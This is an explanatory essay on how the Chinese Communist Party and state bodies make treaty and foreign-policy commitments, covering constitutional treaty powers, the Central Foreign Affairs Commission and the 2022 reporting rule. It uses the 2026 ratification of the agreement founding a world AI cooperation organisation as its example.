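# How the Chinese Communist Party Decides China's Treaty and Foreign Policy Commitments, and What This Means for Agreements on AI

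## Party and state authority over treaties in China

China makes international commitments through both state and Chinese Communist Party institutions. The constitution divides the power to make treaties among the State Council (China's cabinet), the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee (which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions), and the president. The Party, which has governed the country since 1949, settles important questions before these state bodies act, although the constitution's articles on treaties do not mention the Party's leadership. That leadership, known as the Party centre, acts in the name of the larger Central Committee and in practice consists of the general secretary, the Politburo Standing Committee and the Politburo.

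The minister who signs a treaty for China and the legislators who vote on it hold powers much like those of their counterparts elsewhere, but Party leaders have usually already decided in private whether China will be bound. Governments that negotiate with China therefore have to judge how quickly such a system can commit itself, how long its commitments last, and how far to believe them. These questions now bear on AI. In July 2026, governments meeting in Shanghai signed an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body (China Daily, *Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 16 July 2026). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

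### The constitutional division of treaty power

Three articles of China's constitution, which the National People's Congress (NPC) adopted in 1982 and last amended in 2018, divide authority over treaties. Article 89 gives the State Council the power to manage foreign affairs and to conclude treaties and agreements with foreign states. Article 67 lets the NPC Standing Committee decide whether to ratify or abrogate treaties and "important agreements". Ratification is a state's formal confirmation that it is bound by a treaty it has signed. Under Article 81, the president then ratifies or abrogates the treaty, but only "pursuant to decisions" of the Standing Committee, so the president has no formal veto.

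### Two hierarchies, one set of people

Xi Jinping has been president since 2013 and is the most powerful person in China. His power comes from his other post, general secretary of the Party.

The Party's Politburo has about two dozen members and meets roughly once a month. Its Standing Committee, currently seven people, meets about weekly and has the final say on major questions. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a specialised Party body, makes and coordinates foreign policy decisions. The state has a parallel hierarchy of legislature, State Council, ministries and presidency. According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, an online guide to the leadership, the Party decides policy and the state implements it.

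The same people lead both the Party and the state. Three state bodies have a part in treaty-making: the State Council, the NPC Standing Committee and the presidency. Their heads all belong to the seven-person Politburo Standing Committee. Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, heads the State Council as premier. Zhao Leji, who ranks third, chairs the NPC Standing Committee. Xi is president, and he also chairs the Politburo Standing Committee's meetings and sets its agenda. Article 65 of the constitution bars members of the NPC Standing Committee from posts in the executive, the courts, the prosecution service and the supervision commissions, which investigate officials. Zhao therefore could not also be a minister. But the article does not bar them from Party posts, so he can serve with Li and Xi on the Politburo Standing Committee.

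Party discipline also links the Party and state hierarchies at lower levels. The English text of the constitution of the Communist Party of China (CPC) makes it every member's duty to carry out Party decisions (CPC, 2023). Members who disagree may state their reservations and take them as high as the Central Committee, but must carry out the decision in the meantime. Most state bodies also contain a Party group, a committee of senior Party members. Under the regulation on these groups, *中共中央印发《中国共产党党组工作条例》* (CPC Central Committee, 2019), a Party group leads its organisation from within and must obey the Party body that approved its creation.

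In its annual lawmaking plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the NPC Standing Committee promises to apply Party leadership, above all the "centralised, unified leadership" of the Party centre, to every stage of legislation. The plan covers laws rather than treaties, but the same members vote on both.

Sun (2022), in *Statement before the U.S.-China Economic & Security Review Commission*, described authority over foreign policy as "nominally divided" among the legislature, the government and the Party, with the Party dominant because it operates through the other two. "Nominally" is a fair description of who decides, but the state still has a necessary legal role. Other governments sign treaties with the Chinese state, not the Party, and China has no treaty obligation without the state's formal acts.

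### The legal basis of Party leadership

Until 2018 the constitution mentioned the Party only in its Preamble. On 11 March that year the National People's Congress added a sentence to Article 1 declaring Party leadership "the defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics". Delegates passed the full package of amendments by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions.

*Annotated Translation* (2018), by NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, explains that the effect of the 2018 amendment to Article 1 depends on whether the constitution's Preamble has legal force, which Chinese scholars dispute. If at least part of the Preamble does, the amendment may only have reaffirmed the Party's dominance. If none of it does, the amendment wrote one-party rule into constitutional law for the first time and made any competitive multi-party system unconstitutional. The practical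 difference for treaties is small, since the Party centre was deciding major foreign policy questions long before 2018.

Article 5 of the Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China (2023) is more specific than Article 1 of the constitution. It places the conduct of foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership". But neither article names a Party body that must approve a treaty or sets out a procedure for seeking its approval.

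The CPC Central Committee's *中共中央印发《中国共产党重大事项请示报告条例》* (2019), a regulation on the matters that Party organisations must refer upward, lists diplomacy among the subjects under the Party centre's unified management. Party organisations must request a decision before they act, early enough for their superiors to study the matter. In an emergency they may act first and report promptly. Officials who decide matters reserved for the Party centre face disciplinary action. China's 2022 treaty regulations put a related duty into state law, with a reporting rule for treaties that affect vital national interests.

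This arrangement is in some tension with Article 5 of the constitution, which requires every political party to obey the constitution and the law. The Party's own constitution accepts the same limit. A defender of the system would see no conflict, because the Party settles its position and the state bodies then make the legal decision. A critic would reply that the state bodies decide little if their members must vote as the Party directs. Whichever view is right, the practical result for a treaty partner is that China is legally bound only if the state approves, and the state approves anything important only if the Party has approved it first.

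### Treaties, political statements and leaders' consensus

Governments promise things in several forms, and in China the form determines which state bodies take part.

A binding treaty, such as the agreement founding WAICO, creates obligations under international law. China's 1990 law on treaty procedure covers treaties, agreements and "other instruments of the nature of a treaty or agreement" (English text in the *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and CIL, a Singapore research centre). Only some of these need ratification, including treaties of friendship and peace, boundary treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese law and any treaty whose parties agree to require it. The law requires the NPC Standing Committee to publish in its bulletin the treaties it has decided to ratify,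 and the Foreign Ministry to register China's treaties with the United Nations.

A non-binding political statement declares what governments intend to do without legally obliging them to do it. China joined one on AI, the Bletchley Declaration, at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Such a statement needs no vote in the legislature, and a government can abandon it without formally withdrawing.

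Leaders' consensus is the Chinese term for what heads of state agree in talks. When Xi met US President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such an understanding usually creates no legal obligation, and each side may publish its own account of it. Inside China it can still carry more weight than its legal form suggests, because it comes from the Party's general secretary. A 2019 CPC Central Committee regulation requires Party organisations to report upward on how they have carried out Xi's important instructions.

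The state handles a commitment mainly according to its legal form, while the Party handles it according to its importance. A routine consular agreement may bind China without reaching the Politburo. A non-binding statement on military AI would almost certainly go to the Party's top leaders, though no legislator would vote on it.

### Speed, durability and credibility

Whether China could reach an agreement on AI in time is a separate question from whether it would keep one. Speed is how long China takes to get from a serious proposal to a formal commitment. Durability is how long it goes on honouring that commitment, especially once its interests or its leaders change. Credibility is how much reason other states have to expect that China will honour it. They have to judge this beforehand, on incomplete evidence, because durability shows only with time.

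A commitment can be durable without being very credible. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but American defence officials have repeatedly questioned whether the pledge would hold in a war, when its credibility matters most.

The NPC Standing Committee moved quickly on the agreement establishing WAICO, voting to ratify it 113 days after the signing was reported. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, praised this as the fastest possible response to a technology that does not allow for delay. According to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that being the first to ratify showed China's "sincere willingness and firm commitment".

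Quick ratification is weak evidence of credibility. China proposed the organisation and will host it, so the speed shows little about how China would treat an agreement that constrained it. China could presumably also withdraw as quickly as it joined. Under Article 19 of the *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties*, in the Chinese text on the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' website, amending, abrogating or withdrawing from a treaty follows the same procedure as concluding it. For this agreement, approval took under four months. There are not yet grounds to judge whether the commitment will last.

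The end of China's "zero-COVID" policy is a domestic precedent for sudden reversal. China enforced lockdowns and mass testing for almost three years, then dropped the policy within weeks at the end of 2022. According to Asia Society, Xi's dominance makes policies hard to correct, because criticizing a policy amounts to criticizing Xi, but also prone to abrupt change once he decides on a new direction. Both can be true of the same policy at different times. The parallel with treaties is loose, since breaking a treaty has consequences abroad that ending a lockdown does not. But the precedent is a reason to ask how far any Chinese commitment depends on one person's continued support.

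### What outsiders can and cannot know

The Party deliberates in secret, and its constitution obliges members to protect Party secrets as well as state secrets. The rules about secrecy and reporting, however, are easy to find. For example, the Fujian Medical Products Administration, a provincial drug regulator, reprints both the State Secrets Law and the 2019 regulation on referring matters upward in its study booklet *理论学习参考* (2024). The Party also has rules on openness, and the notice that accompanied the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央印发《中国共产党党务公开条例（试行）》* (2017) told Party bodies to draw up catalogues of what they would disclose. An outsider can therefore learn that officials must consult the Party centre on diplomacy, but can rarely learn how it responded.

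Formal state acts are the firmest evidence. Xinhua recorded that Zhao presided on 6 November and that Xi signed six presidential orders on the session's laws and personnel changes. Its report included no tally for the WAICO vote and no mention of an earlier Party decision. It is safe to infer that the Party centre approved the agreement, given the rules and Xi's personal announcement of the organisation in July. It is not known when or in which body it did so, or what objections, if any, were raised.

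Apart from rules and votes, scholars rely mostly on official readouts, which give conclusions but not the arguments, and on memoirs and interviews. This material becomes available late. Sun describes how Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, called two enlarged meetings of the Politburo Standing Committee after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but the detailed source was a 2008 doctoral dissertation. The insiders Sun quoted on which questions reach the top leader spoke in 2011, before Xi took power.

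The evidence for Xi's own years is thinner. Sun relied partly on a 2021 newspaper article by Yang Jiechi, then the Party's senior foreign policy official, which credited China's diplomatic successes to Xi's personal command. Yang was praising his superior, so his account was not neutral. Sun also found it "simply difficult to imagine" members of the Politburo Standing Committee challenging a decision of Xi's. This was a reasonable inference from how the system works, but it was not based on direct observation.

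Such inferences sometimes fail. Asia Society recalls that before the Party congress of October 2022, many analysts in China and abroad believed Xi would include on the new Politburo Standing Committee at least one of three senior officials linked to the Communist Youth League, the power base of his predecessor. He included none of them. That prediction could be checked once the Party published the list of members, but claims about what those members say to one another in private can't be checked in this way.

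## The Party bodies that decide foreign policy

Official doctrine gives authority over diplomacy to the Party centre. China's most senior foreign policy official explained it in a 2018 article, available in English from CSIS, a Washington think tank, as *Deepen the Promotion of Foreign Affairs Work in the New Era*. The first of the article's ten principles includes the rule that "diplomatic authority lies with the Party Central Committee". The Central Committee used the same phrase at its October 2019 meeting. Wu (2021), in *Emergence of the Central Office of Foreign Affairs*, called that announcement unprecedented, although the 2018 article already contained the wording.

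Under this doctrine a ministry has no foreign policy authority of its own. It handles what the Party centre leaves to it, and the centre can take any question back. The doctrine does not specify who decides within the Party. In practice, the general secretary and a few bodies much smaller than the Central Committee make the decisions. The Central Committee formally endorses major changes of strategy. It had 205 members in 2016, according to Jakobson and Manuel's *How are Foreign Policy Decisions Made in China?*, and it meets about once a year.

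### The general secretary, the Standing Committee and the Politburo

The general secretary was in charge of foreign policy long before Xi. Sun attributes this to the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee having made their careers in domestic affairs. Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, each member had a portfolio, and Hu handled foreign and security policy. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, Hu reportedly had to edit China's official reaction himself because, according to Jakobson and Manuel, nobody else wanted to take responsibility for it.

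The insiders whom Sun quoted from 2011 said that ministries settled most procedural matters themselves. Harder questions went to Dai Bingguo, then the senior foreign policy official, who could decide many of them with the Party's foreign affairs office. Dai referred a question to Hu only when he could not decide it with certainty, and Hu referred it to the Standing Committee only when he could not decide it alone. Most questions therefore never reached a collective body, even though Hu was known for seeking consensus.

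The Party very rarely publishes the dates or agendas of the Standing Committee's weekly meetings. According to Jakobson and Manuel, the committee's business includes major decisions on relations with the United States, Japan, Russia and North Korea, as well as emergencies such as border clashes. *Who decides China's foreign policy?* (Yu and Ridout, 2021), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, also lists sovereignty, territorial integrity and the possible dispatch of troops. In a crisis the Party's foreign affairs office can organise a special meeting.

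Scholars disagree about how much the Standing Committee deliberates. The French political scientist Cabestan testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in January 2022 that the committee "probably" just endorsed what the Foreign Ministry had prepared and the Party's office had finalised. Jakobson and Manuel thought a strong enough coalition of members could block a decision. There is some evidence that individual members once had influence. According to Sun, the security chief Zhou Yongkang successfully backed a state oil company's investment in unstable Sudan before 2012. Neither Sun nor Cabestan offers a similar case under Xi.

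The full Politburo had 24 members when it was formed in October 2022. China Brief's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*, a 2025 analysis, counted 28 published accounts of Politburo meetings between the October 2022 Party congress and the end of June 2025, a little under one a month. Jakobson and Manuel presumed that it met every two weeks, so either it meets more often than it announces or they were wrong. The Politburo can consider long-term policy changes, but Cabestan found that its published agendas rarely include foreign policy.

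The Politburo also holds study sessions, which produce no decisions. An outside academic or a government expert typically leads a discussion, and the choice of topic can signal what the leaders consider important, according to the introduction to CSIS's *At the 21st collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. Jakobson and Manuel counted 22 sessions in the first three years or so after Xi took power, five of them on subjects with international relevance. The Politburo has more direct influence through its power to create government departments and reassign their responsibilities, which can change who prepares China's position in a negotiation.

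### From leading small group to Commission

The Central Foreign Affairs Commission grew out of a "leading small group", a type of committee that the Party uses to coordinate departments. According to Wu, Premier Zhao Ziyang nominated Li Xiannian, a colleague on the Politburo Standing Committee, to take charge of foreign relations in February 1981. Li held no state post at the time, so the Party created a group for him to head. Most accounts start in 1981, but China Brief traces earlier forms of the body to 1958.

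The group's first office belonged to the State Council. It was small, advised the leaders, and never outranked the Foreign Ministry. Under Jiang Zemin, who led the Party from 1989, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sat on the Politburo, while the office's director ranked as a deputy minister.

The office gained influence after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. Chinese leaders wanted to talk secretly with the White House, and a little-known office suited this better than a ministry that had to face international opinion. Liu Huaqiu, an official in the office, became the secret liaison and later the office's director. In 1998 Jiang abolished the State Council office and re-created it under the Party's Central Committee, with Liu still in charge at full ministerial rank.

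Later leaders raised the director's rank further. Hu gave the post to Dai Bingguo in 2005 and two years later promoted him to state councillor, a rank above minister, so the director outranked the foreign minister for the first time. Under Xi, the post went to Yang Jiechi, who joined the Politburo in 2017.

In March 2018 the Party turned the group into a commission, as it did with three other leading small groups that Xi chaired. The new Commission also absorbed a separate group on maritime rights. It first met on 15 May 2018. Han's report for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *New Foreign Affairs Commission Sets Tone for China's Diplomacy*, named Xi as the Commission's head, Premier Li Keqiang as deputy head and Vice President Wang Qishan as a member. Two more members of the Politburo Standing Committee attended the meeting, but the official account did not make clear whether they belonged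 to the Commission.

The Party later published the main points of the speech at that meeting as *Strengthen CPC Central Committee Leadership over Foreign Affairs* (Xi, 2018). In it, Xi gave the Commission a role in "policy-making, deliberation and coordination", put local governments' foreign dealings under its leadership, and called for inspections and follow-up to ensure that officials carried out the centre's decisions in full.

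Most scholars treat the 2018 change from a leading small group to a commission as a promotion. Sun reads the new name differently, because "leading small group" suggests leaders deciding together, while "commission" sounds more like a body for consultation and implementation. Both readings can be right, since the Commission may have gained influence over the ministries while its members lost influence relative to Xi.

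Article 9 of the 2023 Law on Foreign Relations makes a "central leading body for foreign affairs" responsible for policy-making, deliberation and coordination. This body studies and sets the national strategy and major policies for foreign relations, guides their implementation and supervises the results. The law does not name the Commission, but the description closely matches the role Xi gave the Commission in 2018. Article 9 opens the law's chapter on powers, ahead of the articles on the legislature, the president and the State Council. It does not mention treaties.

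### The Commission and its Office today

Xi chairs the Commission. Asia Society's *Foreign Affairs* (2024) lists the premier, Li Qiang, as deputy, and a Foreign Ministry notice of 2 December 2026 still gives Li the title of premier. The Party has published no full list of members. From the few official accounts of its meetings, Asia Society concludes that they usually include:

- the vice president
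- the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, public security, state security and commerce
- the heads of the Party departments for propaganda and for relations with foreign parties
- the heads of the agencies for Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and overseas Chinese

No science or technology minister appears on the list, and other Party bodies lead on AI at home.

The Commission seems to meet rarely. When Cabestan testified in January 2022, the Party had announced no meeting since the first one in May 2018. The members may have met in secret, but Cabestan thought the Commission left much of its work to its Office, partly because it is hard to assemble a dozen or more top officials. In 2024, Asia Society still found that the Party rarely publicised the Commission's meetings. When the Commission acts, it makes decisions, assigns tasks to departments and checks on their progress.

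The Office therefore does much of the Commission's work. Agencies send it reports and recommendations. It consults them, tries to reconcile their views and prepares a recommendation for the top leader. It also researches policy, drafts laws on foreign relations, answers enquiries from Party and state bodies and oversees how the Commission's decisions are carried out. Cabestan guessed that it has perhaps 100 to 200 staff. Jakobson and Manuel thought it also had a less visible source of power, because it controls meeting agendas and the flow of documents to senior leaders.

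Its director is Wang Yi, a career diplomat born in 1953. *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (People's Daily, 2026) gave his titles on 13 November as director of the Office and member of the Politburo. In October, *Canciller chino se reúne con delegación de líderes de países insulares* (People's Daily Spanish edition, 2026) had also called him foreign minister. Wang became foreign minister again in July 2023, after the previous minister, Qin Gang, disappeared from public view. Asia Society thought in 2024 that the appointment might be a stopgap, but it has lasted more than three years.

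The Office exists partly to weigh the Foreign Ministry's proposals, including those on treaties, against those of other departments, but Wang currently heads both the Office and the ministry. This probably speeds up the ministry's business. It may also mean that a proposal first gets independent scrutiny from other ministries or from Xi.

### Overlap with the security and military commissions

Xi announced the Central National Security Commission in November 2013. Before then, foreign affairs and national security formally had separate leading small groups, but the two groups shared members and an office. The new commission took over the security work. Xi defines security broadly, to include the economy, technology and culture as well as defence.

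Sun argues that the security commission is senior to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. In the membership lists Sun compared, the security commission had ten Politburo members in 2017 and the foreign affairs commission had two in 2018, not counting Xi and the premier. Sun infers that the security view prevails when both commissions handle a question, as with North Korea's nuclear programme or foreign criticism of China's policies in Xinjiang. Sun adds that treating an issue as a security matter leaves little room for compromise.

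The membership lists are good evidence of rank but weaker evidence of who wins a particular argument, because Xi chairs both bodies and can overrule either. Asia Society describes a milder division of labour, in which the security commission leads in crises and the foreign affairs commission handles overall strategy, but acknowledges that information is scarce. In 2022 Cabestan knew of only one public meeting of the security commission since the 2017 Party congress, and thought coordination depended heavily on how well the heads of the two offices got on.

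Asia Society's 2024 account lists Xi's three deputies on the security commission as Li Qiang, Zhao Leji and Cai Qi, who runs the Party centre's General Office. All four men sit on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, where they form a majority. Zhao also chairs the NPC Standing Committee, which votes on ratification. If the leaders classed a treaty as a security matter, this group could settle almost everything about it.

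The Central Military Commission, also under Xi, commands the armed forces. It directs the navy, the coast guard and the maritime militia in the South and East China Seas, and so shapes relations with China's neighbours without going through diplomats. The defence minister's membership of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission should help the military and the diplomats coordinate, but Cabestan doubted that the military shares all its information. In 2007 the military tested an anti-satellite missile without first agreeing a position with civilian officials, and the Foreign Ministry could not confirm the test for more than a week. Any agreement on military uses of AI would depend on the Central Military Commission for technical facts and for compliance. The commission's membership has been unsettled, and on 27 June 2025 the NPC Standing Committee removed Miao Hua, the military's former political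 chief, from its state version (NPC Observer, 2025).

### Why the Foreign Ministry ranks lower

Foreigners tend to overestimate the Foreign Ministry's power because it negotiates many of China's treaties and speaks for China abroad. The Party bodies described above outrank it and every other ministry under the State Council. Jakobson and Manuel explain that officials of equal rank cannot give each other orders, so the foreign minister cannot instruct the commerce ministry, let alone the army. A dispute between two bodies of equal rank has to go up to one that outranks both.

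Individual officials hold Party rank, as institutions do. In 2016 Jakobson and Manuel calculated that at least 30 people outranked Yang Jiechi, then the top foreign policy professional, and that about 20 more were his equals. They took this as a sign that diplomats mainly supplied information and then managed decisions that others had made. Their finding is now dated, because Yang joined the Politburo in 2017 and Wang Yi succeeded him there in 2022. But Wang's influence comes from that seat and from the Office, so a future foreign minister without them would have much less.

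The Party also supervises the Foreign Ministry from inside. In 2019 it appointed Qi Yu as the ministry's Party secretary. Qi came from the Party's personnel department and had no background in diplomacy. Asia Society calls the appointment "a clear sign" that Xi wanted tighter control over diplomatic appointments.

### What the published rules leave open

On 30 June 2025 the Politburo reviewed regulations for the Central Committee's "decision-making, deliberative and coordinating institutions", a category that appears to include the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), the regulations will standardise how the Party sets up these bodies, what they are responsible for and how they operate. The Politburo told the bodies to concentrate on planning, discussing and overseeing major tasks, and to "avoid taking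 over others' functions or overstepping boundaries". On its face, this means the Commission would set the direction and settle disputes, while the ministries would continue to draft and negotiate.

The Party did not publish the text with this announcement. China Brief noted that no official list of the bodies in this category has ever appeared. It used a list of ten from a Chinese online encyclopedia. That list includes the Central Foreign Affairs Commission but not the Central National Security Commission.

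China Brief set out two readings of the rules. In the first, Xi was tightening control over the system and making it more efficient. In the second, colleagues were making Xi follow formal procedures, and the warning about overstepping was a criticism of Xi's own style. The second reading might explain why the announcement left out the usual tributes to Xi as the Party's "core" and to Xi's thought. Only two of the previous 27 announcements had left them out, and both were about fairly mundane matters. But Xi chaired the meeting, and was still both general secretary and president in November 2026. The rules did not foreshadow a fall from power, though they may have moved some routine decisions to other people.

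No published text specifies which of these bodies must approve a given treaty. The Law on Foreign Relations makes the "central leading body" responsible for strategy and major policies. Under the 2022 reporting rule, treaties that affect vital national interests go to the Central Committee, but the rule does not name the smaller body that responds on its behalf. In 2020 the Central Committee released regulations on its own work, covering its powers and decision-making, according to the website of China's State Council. A foreign negotiator cannot tell from these documents whether approval from Beijing means the agreement of Wang Yi's Office, a vote of the Politburo Standing Committee or a handwritten note from Xi.

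### Personal rule or bargaining

Because so little is written down, scholars have had to infer from cases who actually decides. Sun and Cabestan emphasise Xi's personal control, while Yu and Ridout, like Jakobson and Manuel, emphasise bargaining among ministries, provinces and state-owned companies.

Sun argues that "decision by one authority" has replaced collective leadership. Sun's main example is the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's programme of building infrastructure abroad, which he launched in 2013 and every agency now has to support. Sun also cites the promotion of loyal officials and compulsory study sessions on Xi's ideas about diplomacy, for which the Party issued a collection of 504 of his statements. The study sessions don't show that Xi makes the decisions himself, because the Party could hold the same sessions if he merely approved decisions that others had made.

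Cabestan relies more on institutional structure. Xi chairs all the main bodies that deal with foreign and security policy, so no rival can use one of them as a power base. But Cabestan points out that foreign policy was already concentrated in the general secretary's hands before Xi, and that chairing so many bodies forces Xi to delegate. The Party's offices are too small to manage daily diplomacy and depend on the ministries for staff and expertise. Cabestan therefore thinks that some bargaining continues below the top, though centralisation has reduced it.

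The political scientist Graham Allison developed a theory to explain American decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, in which policy results from bargaining among officials who each defend their own organisation's interests. Yu and Ridout start from this theory and find the same pattern in Chinese foreign aid. The commerce ministry wanted to promote Chinese companies, the Foreign Ministry wanted to improve relations with the recipients, and neither could veto the other's proposals. On climate, the main planning agency preferred quotas for renewable energy, while the environment ministry wanted cuts in total emissions from manufacturing. Provinces and state companies also lobby the leadership and sometimes resist its policies.

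Jakobson and Manuel found through interviews with people inside the system that vague orders from the top leave room for this competition. During disputes over islands in the East and South China Seas, Xi wanted "a determined response" to challenges but did not want to endanger stability, according to an official who helped prepare leadership meetings. Xi did not explain how to do both. Agencies that favoured a harder line quoted the first half of the instruction, and more cautious ones could quote the second.

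Both sides use the Belt and Road Initiative as evidence. Sun focuses on who launched it, while Yu and Ridout focus on what happened next, when four ministries shared responsibility, 15 other agencies had a say in choosing projects, and the finance ministry's concern for returns clashed with the transport ministry's wish to build quickly. One leader can start a programme whose details many organisations then work out. The accounts conflict only over whether those organisations can change the leader's basic choice, and neither side has much evidence on that.

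Personal rule describes decisions about sovereignty, military force, relations with the United States and Xi's own initiatives. Yu and Ridout largely concede this, since they accept that the Politburo Standing Committee decides vital matters. Bargaining describes decisions about aid, climate targets and the details of trade agreements, where leaders lack the time or expertise to settle every point. An issue can also shift from one kind of decision-making to the other. Vice Premier Liu He oversaw the trade negotiations with the first Trump administration, but when trade became less of a priority under President Biden, the work went back to a vice minister of commerce.

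All four works predate the Party congress of October 2022, after which Xi filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies. Bargaining within the top leadership is now less likely, but the leaders have no more time or technical knowledge than before, so ministries probably still shape most of what reaches them. Xi can decide whether China should join a treaty while the ministries bargain over its clauses. His personal announcement of WAICO fits this kind of decision at the top. An agreement that required inspections of data centres or limits on training AI models would draw many more agencies into the bargaining over clauses.

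The disagreement matters to foreign negotiators. Jakobson and Manuel advise them to find and work through Chinese organisations whose interests match their own. If Sun is right, such allies can help draft an agreement, but they will make no progress on anything important until Xi wants one.

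## From a ministry's proposal to Party approval and ratification

Even an agreement that Xi wants has to start as a draft and go through several stages before the final vote. China's 1990 treaty procedure law specifies who acts at each stage, from the first recommendation to the exchange of ratification documents, but none of its 21 articles mentions the Party. The Party's role in this process comes from regulations that the State Council issued in 2022 and from the Party's own rules.

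### The proposal and the negotiating mandate

China can conclude a treaty in the name of the People's Republic, its government, or a single government department, and the choice affects who controls the first draft. For a treaty in the name of the People's Republic, the Foreign Ministry, or another department working jointly with it, recommends negotiations and writes a Chinese draft. For one in the government's name, another department can write the draft itself and then consult the Foreign Ministry. A department that signs in its own name can often decide alone, but it must refer matters to the State Council if they are of major importance or affect other departments' powers.

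The 2022 regulations put the Foreign Ministry in charge of overseeing the conclusion of treaties and guiding other departments through the procedure, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). They also bar local governments from making treaties without special authority. Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage, but it is probably when other ministries have the most influence, since no foreign government has seen the text and the Foreign Ministry cannot overrule a ministry of equal rank.

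The State Council then examines the draft and decides whether China should negotiate and sign. This decision works as a negotiating mandate, although the 1990 law has no term for one. If the talks require major changes, the revised draft must go back to the State Council for a new decision. The law does not define "major", so the delegation and its ministry presumably decide first whether a change qualifies. Chinese negotiators who say they must consult Beijing may be following the law as well as stalling.

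The only sign of the mandate that a foreign delegation can inspect is a document called "full powers", which authorises a person to negotiate or sign for a state. In China, the premier or the foreign minister signs it. Neither needs full powers to act in person, nor does an ambassador dealing with the host country. Full powers prove that the holder may sign, but they are not evidence that the Party centre has approved the text.

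### The 2022 reporting rule

The 1990 law allowed the State Council to write implementing rules, but it did not publish a draft, prepared by the Foreign Ministry, until March 2017. According to Chang (2024), in *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements*, comments closed a month later and nothing more emerged for five years. The government then promulgated a text with a different title on 16 October 2022, the day a Party congress opened in Beijing. The State Council's gazette calls it the "Measures for Administration of the Conclusion of Treaties". It took effect on 1 January 2023. Chang writes that the public does not know how the 2017 draft became the 2022 text.

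The reporting rule covers treaties that involve vital national interests "in fields such as politics, diplomacy, economy, society and security", in the words of Xinhua's English summary. Departments should report such treaties to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes them.

The list of fields excludes very little. A tax treaty is economic, an extradition treaty concerns security, and "such as" leaves room for anything else. The test therefore depends on whether the interests are vital, a word the official summary does not define. State law offers only a loose guide. The National Security Law of 2015 defines security in terms of political power, sovereignty, territorial integrity, public welfare and sustainable development, but it also includes the state's "other major interests", which makes the definition too open-ended to settle borderline cases.

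The summary does not specify who judges whether a treaty meets the threshold. The department proposing the treaty probably makes the first judgement with the Foreign Ministry, and the State Council can correct them. Officials have an incentive to report, because failing to report an important treaty risks discipline for deciding something reserved for the Party centre, while reporting a minor one only wastes a little of the leaders' time. The vagueness also suits the leadership, which can call in any treaty without showing that it meets a test.

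The timing is also loose, because "conclusion" can mean the whole process from negotiation to ratification. A department could therefore satisfy the wording by reporting after signature. Few ministers would risk that with an important agreement, because a signing ceremony publicly commits the leadership. It is safer to report before the State Council approves the draft, and again if the terms change much. This is an inference from how officials would protect themselves, and no published file confirms it.

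*China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022), a summary of the 36 articles by the legal news site China Justice Observer, mentions time limits for opening negotiations, signing, presenting full powers and submitting treaties to the State Council. It does not list the report to the Party centre among these steps. If the centre has no deadline, a file can wait there indefinitely without anyone breaking a rule.

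### Whether "report" means "obtain approval"

The Party's 2019 regulation on referring matters upward distinguishes a *qingshi*, which asks a superior body for instructions or approval, from a *baogao*, which informs it of important matters. An organisation has to wait for an answer to a *qingshi* but may not need one to a *baogao*. On the narrowest reading of "reported", as meaning only a *baogao*, a ministry could notify the Party centre of a vital treaty and proceed without waiting for an answer.

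Other Party rules make that reading hard to defend. China Daily's *全国性的重大政策决定 decisions on major national policies* (2021), an entry in a bilingual glossary of Party terms, gives the rule that only the Central Committee may decide major national policies. Departments can make suggestions, but without authorisation they may not make such decisions or express views on them outside the Party. A treaty that affects vital national interests would nearly always be a major national policy, so the ministry would need the Central Committee's decision whatever the regulations call the document it sends.

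Because of the ban on unauthorised statements, a Chinese ministry can't easily float a treaty proposal in public to see how other governments react. Ideas may come from academics or retired officials instead, and foreign governments have no simple way to tell which of them the leadership has encouraged.

The difference between informing and asking permission may still matter for treaties near the threshold and for progress reports during negotiations. A ministry might reasonably treat a lack of objection as permission, but none of the published summaries explains whether it may do so or how long it would have to wait.

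A treaty that a ministry failed to report would still bind China. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, a state can invoke a breach of its own law to escape a treaty only if the breach was manifest and concerned a fundamentally important rule about who may conclude treaties. A missing internal report would hardly be manifest to a foreign government that had no way of knowing about it.

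The regulations probably changed the published procedure more than the practice. The treaty process set out in the 1990 law could be described in full without mentioning the Party. State rules now make reporting to the Party a formal step, though the requirement is in an administrative regulation rather than a law.

The legislature has given no public sign that it will soon write the step into the law itself. The NPC Standing Committee's lawmaking plan for 2026, as amended in April, lists 34 bills for deliberation and more than 20 others for preparatory work, and the treaty procedure law is not among them. But the plan leaves room for additions, and officials could be working on a revision in private.

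### How the Party's decision reaches state bodies

The Party centre's answer to a ministry takes effect through the ministry's Party group, which receives and adopts it. The group's members then act on it as ministers and vice ministers, signing state documents as officials in any other country would. The answer itself is not a legal act, and no court enforces it or foreign government receives a copy.

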